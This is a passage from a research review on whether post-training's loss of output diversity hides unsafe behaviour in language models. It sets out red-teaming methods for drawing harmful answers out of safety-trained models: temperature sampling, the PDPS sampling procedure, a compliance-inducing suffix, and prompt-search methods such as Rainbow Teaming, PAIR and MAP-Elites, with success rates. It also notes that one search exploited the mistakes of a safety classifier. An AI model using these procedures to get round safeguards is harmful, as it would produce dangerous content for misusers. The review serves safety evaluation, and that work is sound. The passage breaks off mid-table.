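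Wording became less varied on school mathematics, where the index fell from 0.45 to 0.32. But Wu and colleagues found a similar split in some of the models they tested, where token choices became more uncertain on average while final answers became more alike. An evaluator who checks only whether the wording varies could therefore mistake a narrow sample for a broad one.

Measures of distance in meaning can miss disagreement, because two answers can discuss the same things in similar terms and reach opposite conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues also ran pairs of answers through a classifier that decides whether one statement supports or contradicts another. On one set of questions about contested topics, the final Think model had lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, yet contradictions between its answers still outweighed agreements. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions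 reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency. Missing disagreement matters in safety testing, where an answer that encourages something dangerous may look much like one that warns against it.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the format was restricting the answers. The final model's variety changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it rose on all three summarising tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. At least some of the missing variety therefore came back without any change to the weights, although the summaries also got worse, so part of the gain may have come from mistakes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that removing the reasoning recovered no variety and that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing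 how the finished model is run.

### How much of the loss is lost errors

A model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. On six tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by measuring variety among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the first measure fell by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, narrowing among correct answers would account for 60% of the loss.

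By this method, narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming tasks, and less than 10% on the HumanEval programming tasks. The exact shares are uncertain, because the average distances the researchers list for the final Think model on MBPP imply about 65% instead of 38%.

Developers want to remove unsafe answers to harmful requests, just as they want to remove arithmetic errors. Teaching a model to refuse should therefore lower its diversity score on these requests, and a low score could be a sign that safety training worked.

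### Models that are more varied than people

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, challenge the idea that language models are always too repetitive. They compare a model with the people it is supposed to imitate, using the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, the collision ratio is

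R = Σ_a q(a)² / Σ_a p(a)²

R is above 1 when the model's answers are less varied than people's, and below 1 when they are more varied. If people split evenly between two options, two people picked at random agree half the time. Two answers from a model that splits 80 to 20 match 68% of the time, so R is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models, two Gemma and two Qwen. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where they compared programs by structure rather than by exact match, the typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied.

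They also show mathematically why the error can go either way when a model learns from limited data. For the choice of the next token, the average ratio over repeated training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ_a p(a) b(a)) / Σ_a p(a)²

Here b(a) is the average error in the model's probability for token a. The variance between runs and the squared bias can only increase repetition. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the tokens most common in human text, and it can outweigh the other two.

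After training on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models came within 10% of human variety on all three surveys. Training on fewer answers sometimes moved a model further from human variety. One Qwen model that started close to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

These results don't contradict the findings on Olmo 3, because the two studies use different baselines. Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with people and didn't measure them before post-training. A model could lose half its variety in post-training and still write more varied programs than people do. Their results do undermine the assumption that every post-trained model is narrow on every task. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research in which raters preferred conventional answers, so some of the narrowing may come from the ratings rather than the training method.

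### When instructions stop working

A model that gives one kind of answer by default may still give another when asked. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, the narrowing of a model's unprompted answers, from steerability, its ability to take a particular view when a prompt tells it to. Steerability bears more directly on whether a search over prompts can work.

Their experiments used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side at a time, covering both sides of six values. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family life, topics left out of the training. A question counted as steerable only if the model favoured each side's option when told to take that side.

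Early in training, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. Their ability to follow instructions to choose the other side declined more gradually. This decline occurred under supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and it was larger when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of the instruction.

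Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which option it called for. They showed a model a description of one side and asked which option matched it. The model got this wrong on most of the questions where steering failed, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. When they briefly trained the final Llama models to match options with descriptions, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The models' default answers stayed mostly the same.

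This resembles the third sense of "hidden", in which a behaviour returns after a small change to the weights. The models had been easy to steer at the start, so the quick recovery suggests part of the ability remained. But the exercises used wording similar to the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on a closely related task. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a model that had never had the ability.

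A model with steerability close to zero can still have a substantial chance of giving the other answer. The test only records which option is more likely, so a model that gives the requested option 30% of the time fails the question, as does a model that never gives it. Ten samples from a model with the 30% rate would include the requested option at least once 97% of the time. The researchers also used fixed steering instructions, whereas a search would try many. In free-form answers, steerability declined later, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

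Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training in these experiments one-sided, and they say it isn't meant to represent commercial models. Safety training is often one-sided too, since it pushes a model towards refusing certain requests. If it has a similar effect, searching over prompts may become less productive as training gets stronger, and fine-tuning the tested model may become more useful. This is a guess, because a preference for individualism is very different from a willingness to help with a crime.

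### From less variety to hidden harm

The argument that diversity collapse hides unsafe behaviour has several steps, some better supported than others. Post-training made the answers of the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 much less varied on ordinary tasks. Theory and the way models compute probabilities both imply that suppressed answers keep some probability. Angell and colleagues also found direct evidence that unsafe behaviour can survive post-training when they drew harmful answers from Llama by repeated sampling.

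These four studies don't show that a general loss of variety makes unsafe answers rare. Karouzos and colleagues, Skobelev and colleagues, and Dierking and colleagues measured variety in harmless answers, and none of them counted unsafe answers before and after post-training. Angell and colleagues did count unsafe answers, but safety training that targets harmful requests could have made those answers rare by itself.

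Rare behaviour also barely changes a diversity score. Suppose a model's harmless answers are 0.12 apart on average, and a harmful answer is 0.50 away from any of them. The model's score is 0.1200 if it never gives the harmful answer and 0.1208 if it gives it once in 1,000 times. No experiment with 16 samples per prompt could detect that difference, because only about one prompt in 60 would get the harmful answer. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer or rules them out.

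A loss of variety hides a behaviour only when the model's outputs concentrate on something else. If they concentrate on a fault, the loss can make it easier to find, because nearly every sample shows the error. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Olmo 3 models' most frequent answer among 16 samples was correct less often than a single sampled answer.

Researchers could use the Olmo 3 checkpoints to test directly whether unsafe answers become rare because of safety training or because of a general loss of variety. They could give the model the same harmful requests after each training stage and estimate the probability of an unsafe answer, using importance sampling where plain sampling finds none. In the Think line, almost all of the loss of general variety happened during supervised fine-tuning. If unsafe answers became rare at that stage even without safety examples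 in the training data, the general loss of variety would be a likely cause. If they became rare only when the model trained on refusals, safety training would be the better explanation.

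## Can higher temperature or diverse selection of samples recover suppressed behaviours?

If post-training leaves a behaviour in the output distribution but makes it rare, an evaluator can look for it without searching for new prompts or changing the weights. The simplest way is to raise the temperature. Other ways are to ask the model for several answers at once, or to start many answers and finish only those that differ from one another. Raising the temperature helps up to a point, beyond which the answers become nonsense. Selecting varied answers works better, but mainly because it reduces the compute needed for a large sample.

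### Why temperature is a blunt tool

A higher temperature raises the probability of all unlikely text relative to likely text, and most unlikely text is nonsense. Suppose a model responds to a request with a safe answer 98.9% of the time and a coherent unsafe answer 0.1% of the time. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 gibberish strings, each with a probability of one in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, we apply the temperature to whole answers, so each probability P becomes P^(1/T) before rescaling.

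At a temperature of 2, this means taking the square root of each probability. The unsafe answer's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.032, and each gibberish string's weight rises from 0.000001 to 0.001. But there are 10,000 gibberish strings, so their combined weight is 10, compared with 0.99 for the safe answer. The table shows the probabilities after rescaling.

| Temperature | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Gibberish | Unsafe share of coherent answers |
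|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 49.6% | 0.5% | 49.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.3% | 90.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 9.1% |

The unsafe answer is most common near a temperature of 1.5, where it makes up about 0.5% of samples. That cuts the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it from about 3,000 to about 600, but half of those samples are gibberish. At a temperature of 3, the unsafe answer is as rare as at the start.

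Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gives the largest gain, making the unsafe answer about 100 times as likely. Many evaluators sample below 1, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Returning to 1 reverses the evaluator's own setting, not an effect of post-training.

The last column shows that, among coherent answers, the unsafe one keeps getting more common as the temperature rises. An evaluator who could recognise gibberish after a few tokens and stop generating it would therefore benefit much more from a high temperature.

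Real sampling programs apply temperature to each token, because rescaling whole answers would require adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. The two methods can give quite different results. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, and a complying opening has a probability of 0.1%, a token-level temperature of 2 raises it to about 3%. But it also flattens the probabilities for every later token. If sensible tokens together have a probability of 99.9% at each step, a 100-token answer avoids nonsense about 90% of the time. If the higher temperature lowers that probability to 95% per step, only 0.6% of 100-token answers avoid nonsense.

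In Mattei and Loureiro's toy model, raising the token-level temperature can even reduce variety. The model writes two tokens, each of which is 0 or 1. The first has a 51% chance of being 1. After a 1, the second token is almost a coin toss, but after a 0 it is another 0 in 99% of cases. Raising the temperature evens out the first choice and so moves probability towards 0, which has only one likely continuation. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the effective number of answers from about 2.94 to 2.87. The loss is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

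### Tests of higher temperature

Variety alone is a poor measure of success, because random text is very varied. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, use two measures instead. Precision is how much of a model's output is plausible, and recall is how much of the plausible range the output covers. If P is a reference distribution, such as human text, and Q is the model's distribution, then

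precision: α_λ = Σ_y min(λP(y), Q(y))

recall: β_λ = Σ_y min(P(y), Q(y)/λ)

Precision uses a large value of λ and recall a small one. With λ = 0.1, an answer counts as fully covered in recall once the model gives it at least a tenth of its reference probability. If the reference distribution in the example above gives each of the two coherent answers a probability of one half, recall is 0.51 at a temperature of 1, 0.55 at 1.5, 0.53 at 2 and 0.11 at 3.

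Verine and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of text, that recall falls once the temperature passes some point. The result holds if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable next tokens, or if the model is already fairly accurate. Recall commonly rises to a peak, then falls below its level at a temperature of 1. It falls because grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most points in a text, while a language model gives every token some probability.

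Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested whether a temperature that produces the right amount of variety also produces the right text. They gave OLMo, a base model with about one billion parameters, short openings from its public training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's continuations were about 12% less varied than the real text, by an entropy-based count of distinguishable outputs, so some narrowing happens before post-training.

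A temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy to that of the training data, but about 7% of the output fell outside the estimated range of real continuations. Wu and Farnia's method samples ten continuations of each opening and gives more weight to the under-represented ones, which left about 2% outside the range.

They also had an independent language model score how unexpected each text was. Real text scored 4.68, the high-temperature text 4.94 and the reweighted text 3.71. Neither method reproduced the data, and the reweighted text was further from the real score, though Wu and Farnia treat a lower score as better. The continuations were only a few tokens long, and a high temperature probably does more damage over a full answer. Reweighting is of little use for finding hidden behaviour because it can't add anything missing from the ten samples.

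In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two faults in next-token probabilities across 14 models and a range of harmless tasks. Models don't reliably rank sensible tokens above nonsensical ones (a fault of order), and they give most of the probability to a few tokens, leaving a long tail of sensible and nonsensical tokens to share the rest (a fault of shape). A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, including the nonsensical tokens.

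To find out which tokens were sensible, they tried candidates one at a time, let the model complete the text with its most likely tokens, and had a judge model rate the result. In one step of a story by a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, some sensible tokens ranked far down, among nonsensical ones. When this happens, any rule that cuts off the lowest-ranked tokens, as top-p does, must either exclude sensible tokens or include nonsensical ones.

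Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested an ideal filter that removed only the tokens labelled as nonsense, and only in the first two steps of an answer. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.25 for both top-p and unfiltered sampling. The best ordinary method, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, reached 0.33. The researchers had tuned the temperature and cut-off of each ordinary method to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers valid. The scores varied a lot between cases, but the averages suggest that the models had sensible alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reached.

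The losses also build up as an answer gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for an idealised model in which probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and all sensible tokens rank above the rest. If almost every answer must be valid, the effective number of answers is at most about 1/2^m of all valid answers, where m is the number of points at which more than one token would work. With ten such points, the model effectively covers at most about one in 1,000 valid answers.

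A model's ranking of tokens is sometimes correct. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, a sampling rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step produced every state equally often, with no invalid answers. On a task that simple, a high temperature works well once something else removes the invalid tokens.

Removing invalid answers isn't always enough, though. *Sample What You Say* (2026) measures how closely a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers follow a target distribution. Temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5 reduced the error by at most 9.5%. Deleting every invalid outcome and rescaling the probabilities of the rest made the error slightly larger. The main fault in that test was that the model gave too much probability to the most likely valid outcomes.

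### Why raters' tastes act like a low temperature

Some of this favouritism may come from the people who rate answers for preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and argue that it plays a central role in mode collapse.

The formula for the optimum of KL-regularised training shows why such a bias would act like a lower temperature. Suppose the reward for an answer is its real merit, r₀, plus a bonus for being typical, α ln π_base(y | x), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula gives

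π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r₀(x, y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3 and the temperature is about 0.33. If the base model gave one answer ten times as often as another equally good one, the trained model would give it 1,000 times as often.

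In theory, a high temperature could reverse this. Sampling whole answers from the trained model at a temperature of 3 would restore the base model's balance between equally good answers. It would also weaken the effect of differences in reward. If an unsafe answer earned 1 less reward than a safe one, training would have cut its odds by a factor of 22,000, but at a temperature of 3 that factor would be only 28. In practice, raising the temperature doesn't reverse training this cleanly, because the setting acts on tokens rather than whole answers and real training doesn't reach the optimum that the formula describes.

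Typicality bias in preference data also can't directly explain every case of collapse. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety before preference training began. But its fine-tuning examples came from two other models, which may have picked up the bias from their own training.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no further training. The user asks once for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for a joke five times. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and more capable models gained more. The method relies on a difference between describing a range of answers and sampling from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states this difference in its title.

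At least some of the benefit may come from the list rather than the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that asked for one random answer at a time with a prompt that asked for all possible answers in a list. They scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. With the best of 18 models for each prompt, the list scored 23.8% and single answers 18.5%. Each item in a list depends on the items before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across independent samples. However, quality declined later in the list, and answers requested one at a time were better on average.

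These prompts have drawbacks for a safety evaluator. They change the question, so a failure in the list is weak evidence of how often the original question would produce it. The probability the model writes next to each answer is also generated text, so the evaluator would have to check it against real samples. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling increased variety without making the models less safe, which suggests that it doesn't bring out many of the unsafe answers that training has suppressed. The method may also fail on small models, since *Sample What You Say* found that it did poorly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

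### Finishing only the answers that differ

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*. They first gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 requests from each of four public sets of harmful requests. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer rose as they drew more answers, as the at-least-one formula predicts. With 64 answers per request, this share also rose with temperature and top-p. Over the range they tested, raising the temperature therefore added more unsafe answers than it replaced with gibberish.

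Most of the answers were still refusals, and generating hundreds of refusals in full wastes computing time. Hajra and colleagues therefore developed Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which starts many answers and drops the repetitive ones early. To produce 16 answers, PDPS works as follows.

1. Start 1,024 answers to the same request and write 64 tokens of each.
2. Keep a varied subset of 256 and add 64 tokens to each.
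3. Keep 64 of those and add 128 tokens to each.
4. Keep 16 of those and add up to 256 tokens to each.

To produce 64 answers, the method stops dropping answers when 64 are left and adds up to 384 tokens to each. At every selection, it looks for the subset A of n partial answers that maximises

(1/n) Σ_{s∈A} q(s) + λ × [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{pairs s,s′ in A} d(s, s′)

The first term is average quality, where q(s) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in s and is therefore low for gibberish. The second term is the average distance in meaning between pairs of partial answers, calculated from the model's internal activations. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the program repeatedly adds the partial answer that raises the score most. This shortcut always reaches at least half of the best possible score.

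Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64, which makes variety count for far more than quality. A gain of 0.01 in average distance counts as much as a gain of 0.64 in average quality, which is scored from 0 to 1. The selection also ignores whether an answer looks harmful, so a judge's mistakes about harm don't affect which answers are selected.

The method works because refusals resemble one another. Suppose 1,014 of the 1,024 partial answers are refusals. A random subset of 64 has only about a 48% chance of including any of the other ten. A subset chosen for variety will probably include most of them, because a 64th refusal adds almost nothing to the average distance.

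Hajra and colleagues compared PDPS with independent sampling and with diverse beam search, an older method that writes several answers in parallel and penalises them for using the same tokens. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion on all four sets of requests. The table shows the average share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer.

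| Finished answers per request | PDPS | Independent sampling | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

PDPS did better than independent sampling for every model and every set of requests. Diverse beam search did worst on average, and increasing its penalty for repeated tokens made it worse. On one set of requests to the smaller Llama model, raising the penalty from 1 to 64 lowered the success rate from 0.22 to 0.14 and reduced the number of answers that contained any text from about 22 to 11 out of 64. Such a penalty can therefore disrupt the writing without producing new kinds of answer.

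In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PDPS rose as the temperature increased from 0.4 to about 1, then fell. Hajra and colleagues attribute the fall to increasingly random answers.

### How much of the gain is a saving in cost

PDPS starts 1,024 answers and finishes only some of them. If it finished them all, the result would be an ordinary independent sample, so on average PDPS can't find more failures than that sample would.

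Across the 16 combinations of model and request set, 1,024 independent answers succeeded on an average of 96.5% of requests, while 64 answers from PDPS succeeded on 96.3%. PDPS scored higher in a few combinations, most clearly on one set of requests to the smaller Llama model, where it succeeded on 81% compared with 73%. With only 100 requests per set, a gap of that size could be due to chance. With 16 answers, PDPS did clearly worse than the 1,024 independent answers for most of the models.

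The advantage of PDPS is therefore mostly speed. Producing 64 answers took 8% to 29% as long as producing 1,024. The time saving was smallest for short answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, because starting 1,024 answers is a large part of the work when the answers are short.

The table above overstates the advantage, though, because it compares the methods at equal numbers of finished answers and leaves out the unfinished ones. At 512 tokens per answer, PDPS generates about 106,000 tokens per request to produce 64 answers, while independent sampling generates about 33,000. For 16 answers, PDPS generates more than 11 times as many tokens. With the computing needed for 64 PDPS answers, an evaluator could instead draw about 208 independent ones. Their success rate would be between the 0.70 for 64 answers and the 0.965 for 1,024, or a little above 0.8 by rough interpolation. PDPS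 would probably still be ahead, but by less than the table suggests.

Judging fewer answers also saves work, especially when people do the judging, and it limits false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag at least one answer for 64% of requests with 1,024 harmless answers, but for only 6% of requests with 64 harmless answers. The result for the full sample may therefore include more mistakes than the result for PDPS. But a method that prefers unusual text may pick out more of the incoherent answers that a judge mistakes for unsafe ones.

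The unsafe answers from PDPS were also more varied than those from the other methods. On one set of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, their average distance in meaning was 0.47, compared with 0.31 for independent sampling and 0.24 for diverse beam search. Hajra and colleagues then trained a model to avoid the unsafe answers each method had found, and tested it with 64 independent answers per request. Its failure rate fell from 75% to 24% after training on the PDPS answers, to 36% with independent sampling and to 41% with diverse beam search. They attribute the larger drop to the greater variety, but PDPS had also found unsafe answers to more of the requests, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference.

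PDPS depends on unsafe answers being far from refusals in meaning. Hajra and colleagues found that this was mostly true for harmful instructions, but they call it an observation, not a guarantee. It is less likely to hold for behaviours such as slightly reckless advice, where the bad answer may closely resemble a good one. PDPS also uses the model's internal activations. When these aren't available, Hajra and colleagues suggest measuring distances with a second, open model, but they haven't tested this.

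All the models were small and open-weight, and most gave an unsafe answer to nearly every request within 1,024 tries. In a test on the larger Qwen3-32B, however, 1,024 independent answers succeeded on only 56% of one set of requests, compared with 43% for 64 answers from PDPS and 15% for 64 independent answers. Changing the prompt made far more difference than choosing which answers to finish. When Hajra and colleagues added a short suffix to each request that made the model more likely to comply, the success rate for 64 answers rose to 100% for PDPS and 99% for independent sampling.

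## Does quality-diversity search over prompts find more failures at equal cost?

Hajra and colleagues found that changing the prompt made far more difference than choosing which answers to finish, so evaluators may make better use of their budget by searching over prompts. Quality-diversity search has outperformed randomly chosen prompts by a wide margin, but its advantage over methods that pursue a single goal is smaller and less consistent. Few of the comparisons gave every method the same budget, and the advantage shrinks as the baseline gets stronger.

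### How Rainbow Teaming works

Researchers had used MAP-Elites on robots and small networks before Samvelyan and colleagues adapted it to prompts in 2024. They called their method Rainbow Teaming. Their grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as slang and role play. In this method, one language model, the mutator, rewrites prompts, and another, the judge, compares the answers given by the target, which is the model under test. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 served as both mutator and judge.

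1. Pick a stored prompt at random, then pick the cell to work on, favouring cells whose current prompt does poorly.
2. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the chosen cell's risk category and then to fit its style.
3. Drop the result if its wording is too close to its parent's. This removed about 24% of the rewrites.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Show the judge the new answer and the answer that the cell's current prompt got. Keep the prompt that led to the more unsafe answer.

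Rainbow Teaming treats each prompt the mutator writes as fitting the chosen cell, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites checks where a new prompt belongs.

The judge compares pairs because, on a fixed scale, no prompt could beat one that already had the top score, and the cell would stop improving. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. This version did better than the pairwise version when Llama Guard measured success, but worse when GPT-4 did. The search had apparently found prompts that exploited Llama Guard's mistakes.

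### What it found and what it cost

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and all four rates are averages of three runs. These were small open models of the time, but the rate was also at least 90% for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

These rates describe only the prompts that the search kept. Each step handled a batch of 16 or 32 prompts (the paper gives both numbers), so a run produced between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates, or at least 320 per cell. If each new prompt had only a 1% chance of success, 320 of them would include at least one success 96% of the time. A method that learned nothing from its earlier prompts could therefore also fill most of the grid, as long as it recognised its successes.

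Generating the target's answers took a small part of Rainbow Teaming's compute. Each candidate required two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge. An evaluator who samples an answer and has a model judge it once makes two calls. For the same number of answers from the target, Rainbow Teaming makes 3.5 times as many calls, and six out of seven of its calls go to a model with 70 billion parameters.

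Evaluators can get more from each search by using its prompts on several models. On average, prompts were about half as successful on a new model as on the one they were evolved against, but the results varied widely. Prompts evolved against Vicuna worked on Mistral 93% of the time, while prompts evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

A second search can also find failures that an existing set of test prompts no longer triggers. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the held-out prompts from the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, it ended with a success rate of 39%.

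### How much the archive adds

Samvelyan and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the method. "Same Cell Mutations" only rewrites a prompt within its own cell, so a success with one kind of risk can't become the starting point for another. "No Stepping Stones" ignores the stored prompts and has the mutator write a new prompt for each risk category, then adapt that prompt's style. Both had lower attack success rates than the full method on Llama 2-chat 7B.

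No Stepping Stones is the closest the paper comes to a sampling baseline, although it samples new prompts from the mutator, not new answers from the target. The paper gives exact figures for this comparison in another test, a search for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly. The grid sorted questions by topic, length and question word. A question scored 1 if a judge found it factual and preferred a larger model's answer. An unsuccessful question scored 0.1 if its cell was empty.

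| | Full method | No Stepping Stones |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Coverage | 97% | 90% |
| Similarity between questions (lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The scoring rule implies that the full method found 16% to 27% more successful questions, depending on whether the average fitness includes empty cells. The gain is modest, and writing new questions from scratch covered most of the grid. Trivia may be an easy case, because a small model gets many facts wrong and a search has less need for intermediate questions that lead to successful ones.

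Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an older method in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for one harmful request based on the target's answers. Both methods used the same 100 requests and the same model to write the attacks, and a prompt counted as successful if any of four answers to it was harmful. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11 according to Llama Guard, but on only 7 and 1 according to the benchmark's own classifier. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, though its count was almost six times higher under Llama Guard.

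The budgets in that test weren't clearly equal either. PAIR generated 2,000 prompts in total. Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts appear to be the final contents of its grid, with ten styles for each request. The search that produced them handled 64 prompts at every step.

### A comparison with 15,000 queries each

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same 15,000 queries to the target. Its grid had 625 cells, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt made its request, from a plain question to a metaphor, and the other for how much authority the user claimed. A language model placed each prompt on both axes. Two judge models rated the target's answer from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating became the prompt's score. A cell counted as failing if its highest score was above 0.5.

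MAP-Elites started from 100 prompts. Half of its mutations moved a prompt along one of the two axes, and the rest paraphrased it, swapped names, combined it with another prompt or made other changes. The baselines were PAIR, TAP (which explores several branches of rewrites and drops the weak ones), GCG (which adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt) and random prompts. The table gives the number of filled cells, calculated from the published coverage, and the number of failing cells.

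| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Failing | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | Failing | GPT-5-Mini: filled | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 | 452 | 0 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 | 366 | 0 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 | 188 | 0 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 | 217 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Random prompts | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 56 | 0 |

MAP-Elites found 12 times as many failing cells as random prompts on Llama-3-8B and almost 50 times as many on GPT-OSS-20B. PAIR came much closer to MAP-Elites, filling nearly as many cells on Llama and far more on GPT-OSS, although MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells on GPT-OSS. PAIR did this without using the grid, while half of MAP-Elites' mutations were aimed at moving around it. Counting cells on this grid therefore favours MAP-Elites, and PAIR's coverage suggests that ordinary rewriting already spreads prompts widely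 along these two axes.

The paper describes the random baseline only as "random prompt sampling" and doesn't say where the prompts came from. The baseline filled only 33 cells with 15,000 queries, which is very few given that MAP-Elites started from 100 prompts chosen for their variety. The random prompts may have come from a small pool, or most may have been too harmless to count. A prompt's position depends only on its wording, so the same random prompts should fill about the same cells for every target, but they filled 33, 5 and 56 cells on different targets. The settings require a score of at least 0.05 to fill an empty cell, which would exclude prompts with harmless answers and might explain the difference. A baseline that wrote new attacks, as No Stepping Stones did, would have been much harder to beat.

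Some of the paper's figures can't be right. GCG can't have 173 failing cells on Llama if it filled only 45. Random prompts' coverage on GPT-5-Mini is 9% in the main table but 5% in another.

Munshi and colleagues ran each baseline three times but gave no margins of error for the main results. All but one of the 14 coverage figures correspond to a whole number of cells. Averages of three runs would do so only about a third of the time, so the figures probably come from single runs or are medians. The results for five other models, with 3,000 queries each, show how much MAP-Elites can vary between runs. It found 85 failing cells on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1, and 146 on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77. Chance can't explain a gap of 370 to 30, but it could well explain one of 370 to 291 if results on Llama-3-8B vary as much as those on Mistral.

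The choice of score to guide the search mattered about as much as the choice between MAP-Elites and PAIR. When Munshi and colleagues replaced the ten harm ratings with an ordinary toxicity score, the number of failing cells on Llama fell from 370 to 288.

The highest score any method got from GPT-5-Mini was 0.50, which did not exceed the threshold for a failure. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong safety training, but the cells that MAP-Elites filled averaged 0.47, so most were just below the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would count at least two thirds of them as failures. People would need to check the two judges' ratings to determine whether a score of 0.47 means the model was safe or borderline.

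### Keeping several prompts in each cell

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell and discards the loser of each comparison, even if it also worked. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell keep every prompt that scores above 0.6. Its mutator generates 20 candidates at each step, and a small version of Llama Guard scores each answer separately, which avoids the very large number of comparisons needed to judge 20 new prompts against everything in a crowded cell.

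They ran both methods for 1,000 steps on four targets with 7 to 9 billion parameters, starting from each of six sets of harmful questions. To make the archives comparable, they took only the highest-scoring prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. The table shows the range of attack success rates over the six sets and the average running time.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell | Hours: Rainbow Teaming | Hours: RainbowPlus |
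|---|---|---|---|---|
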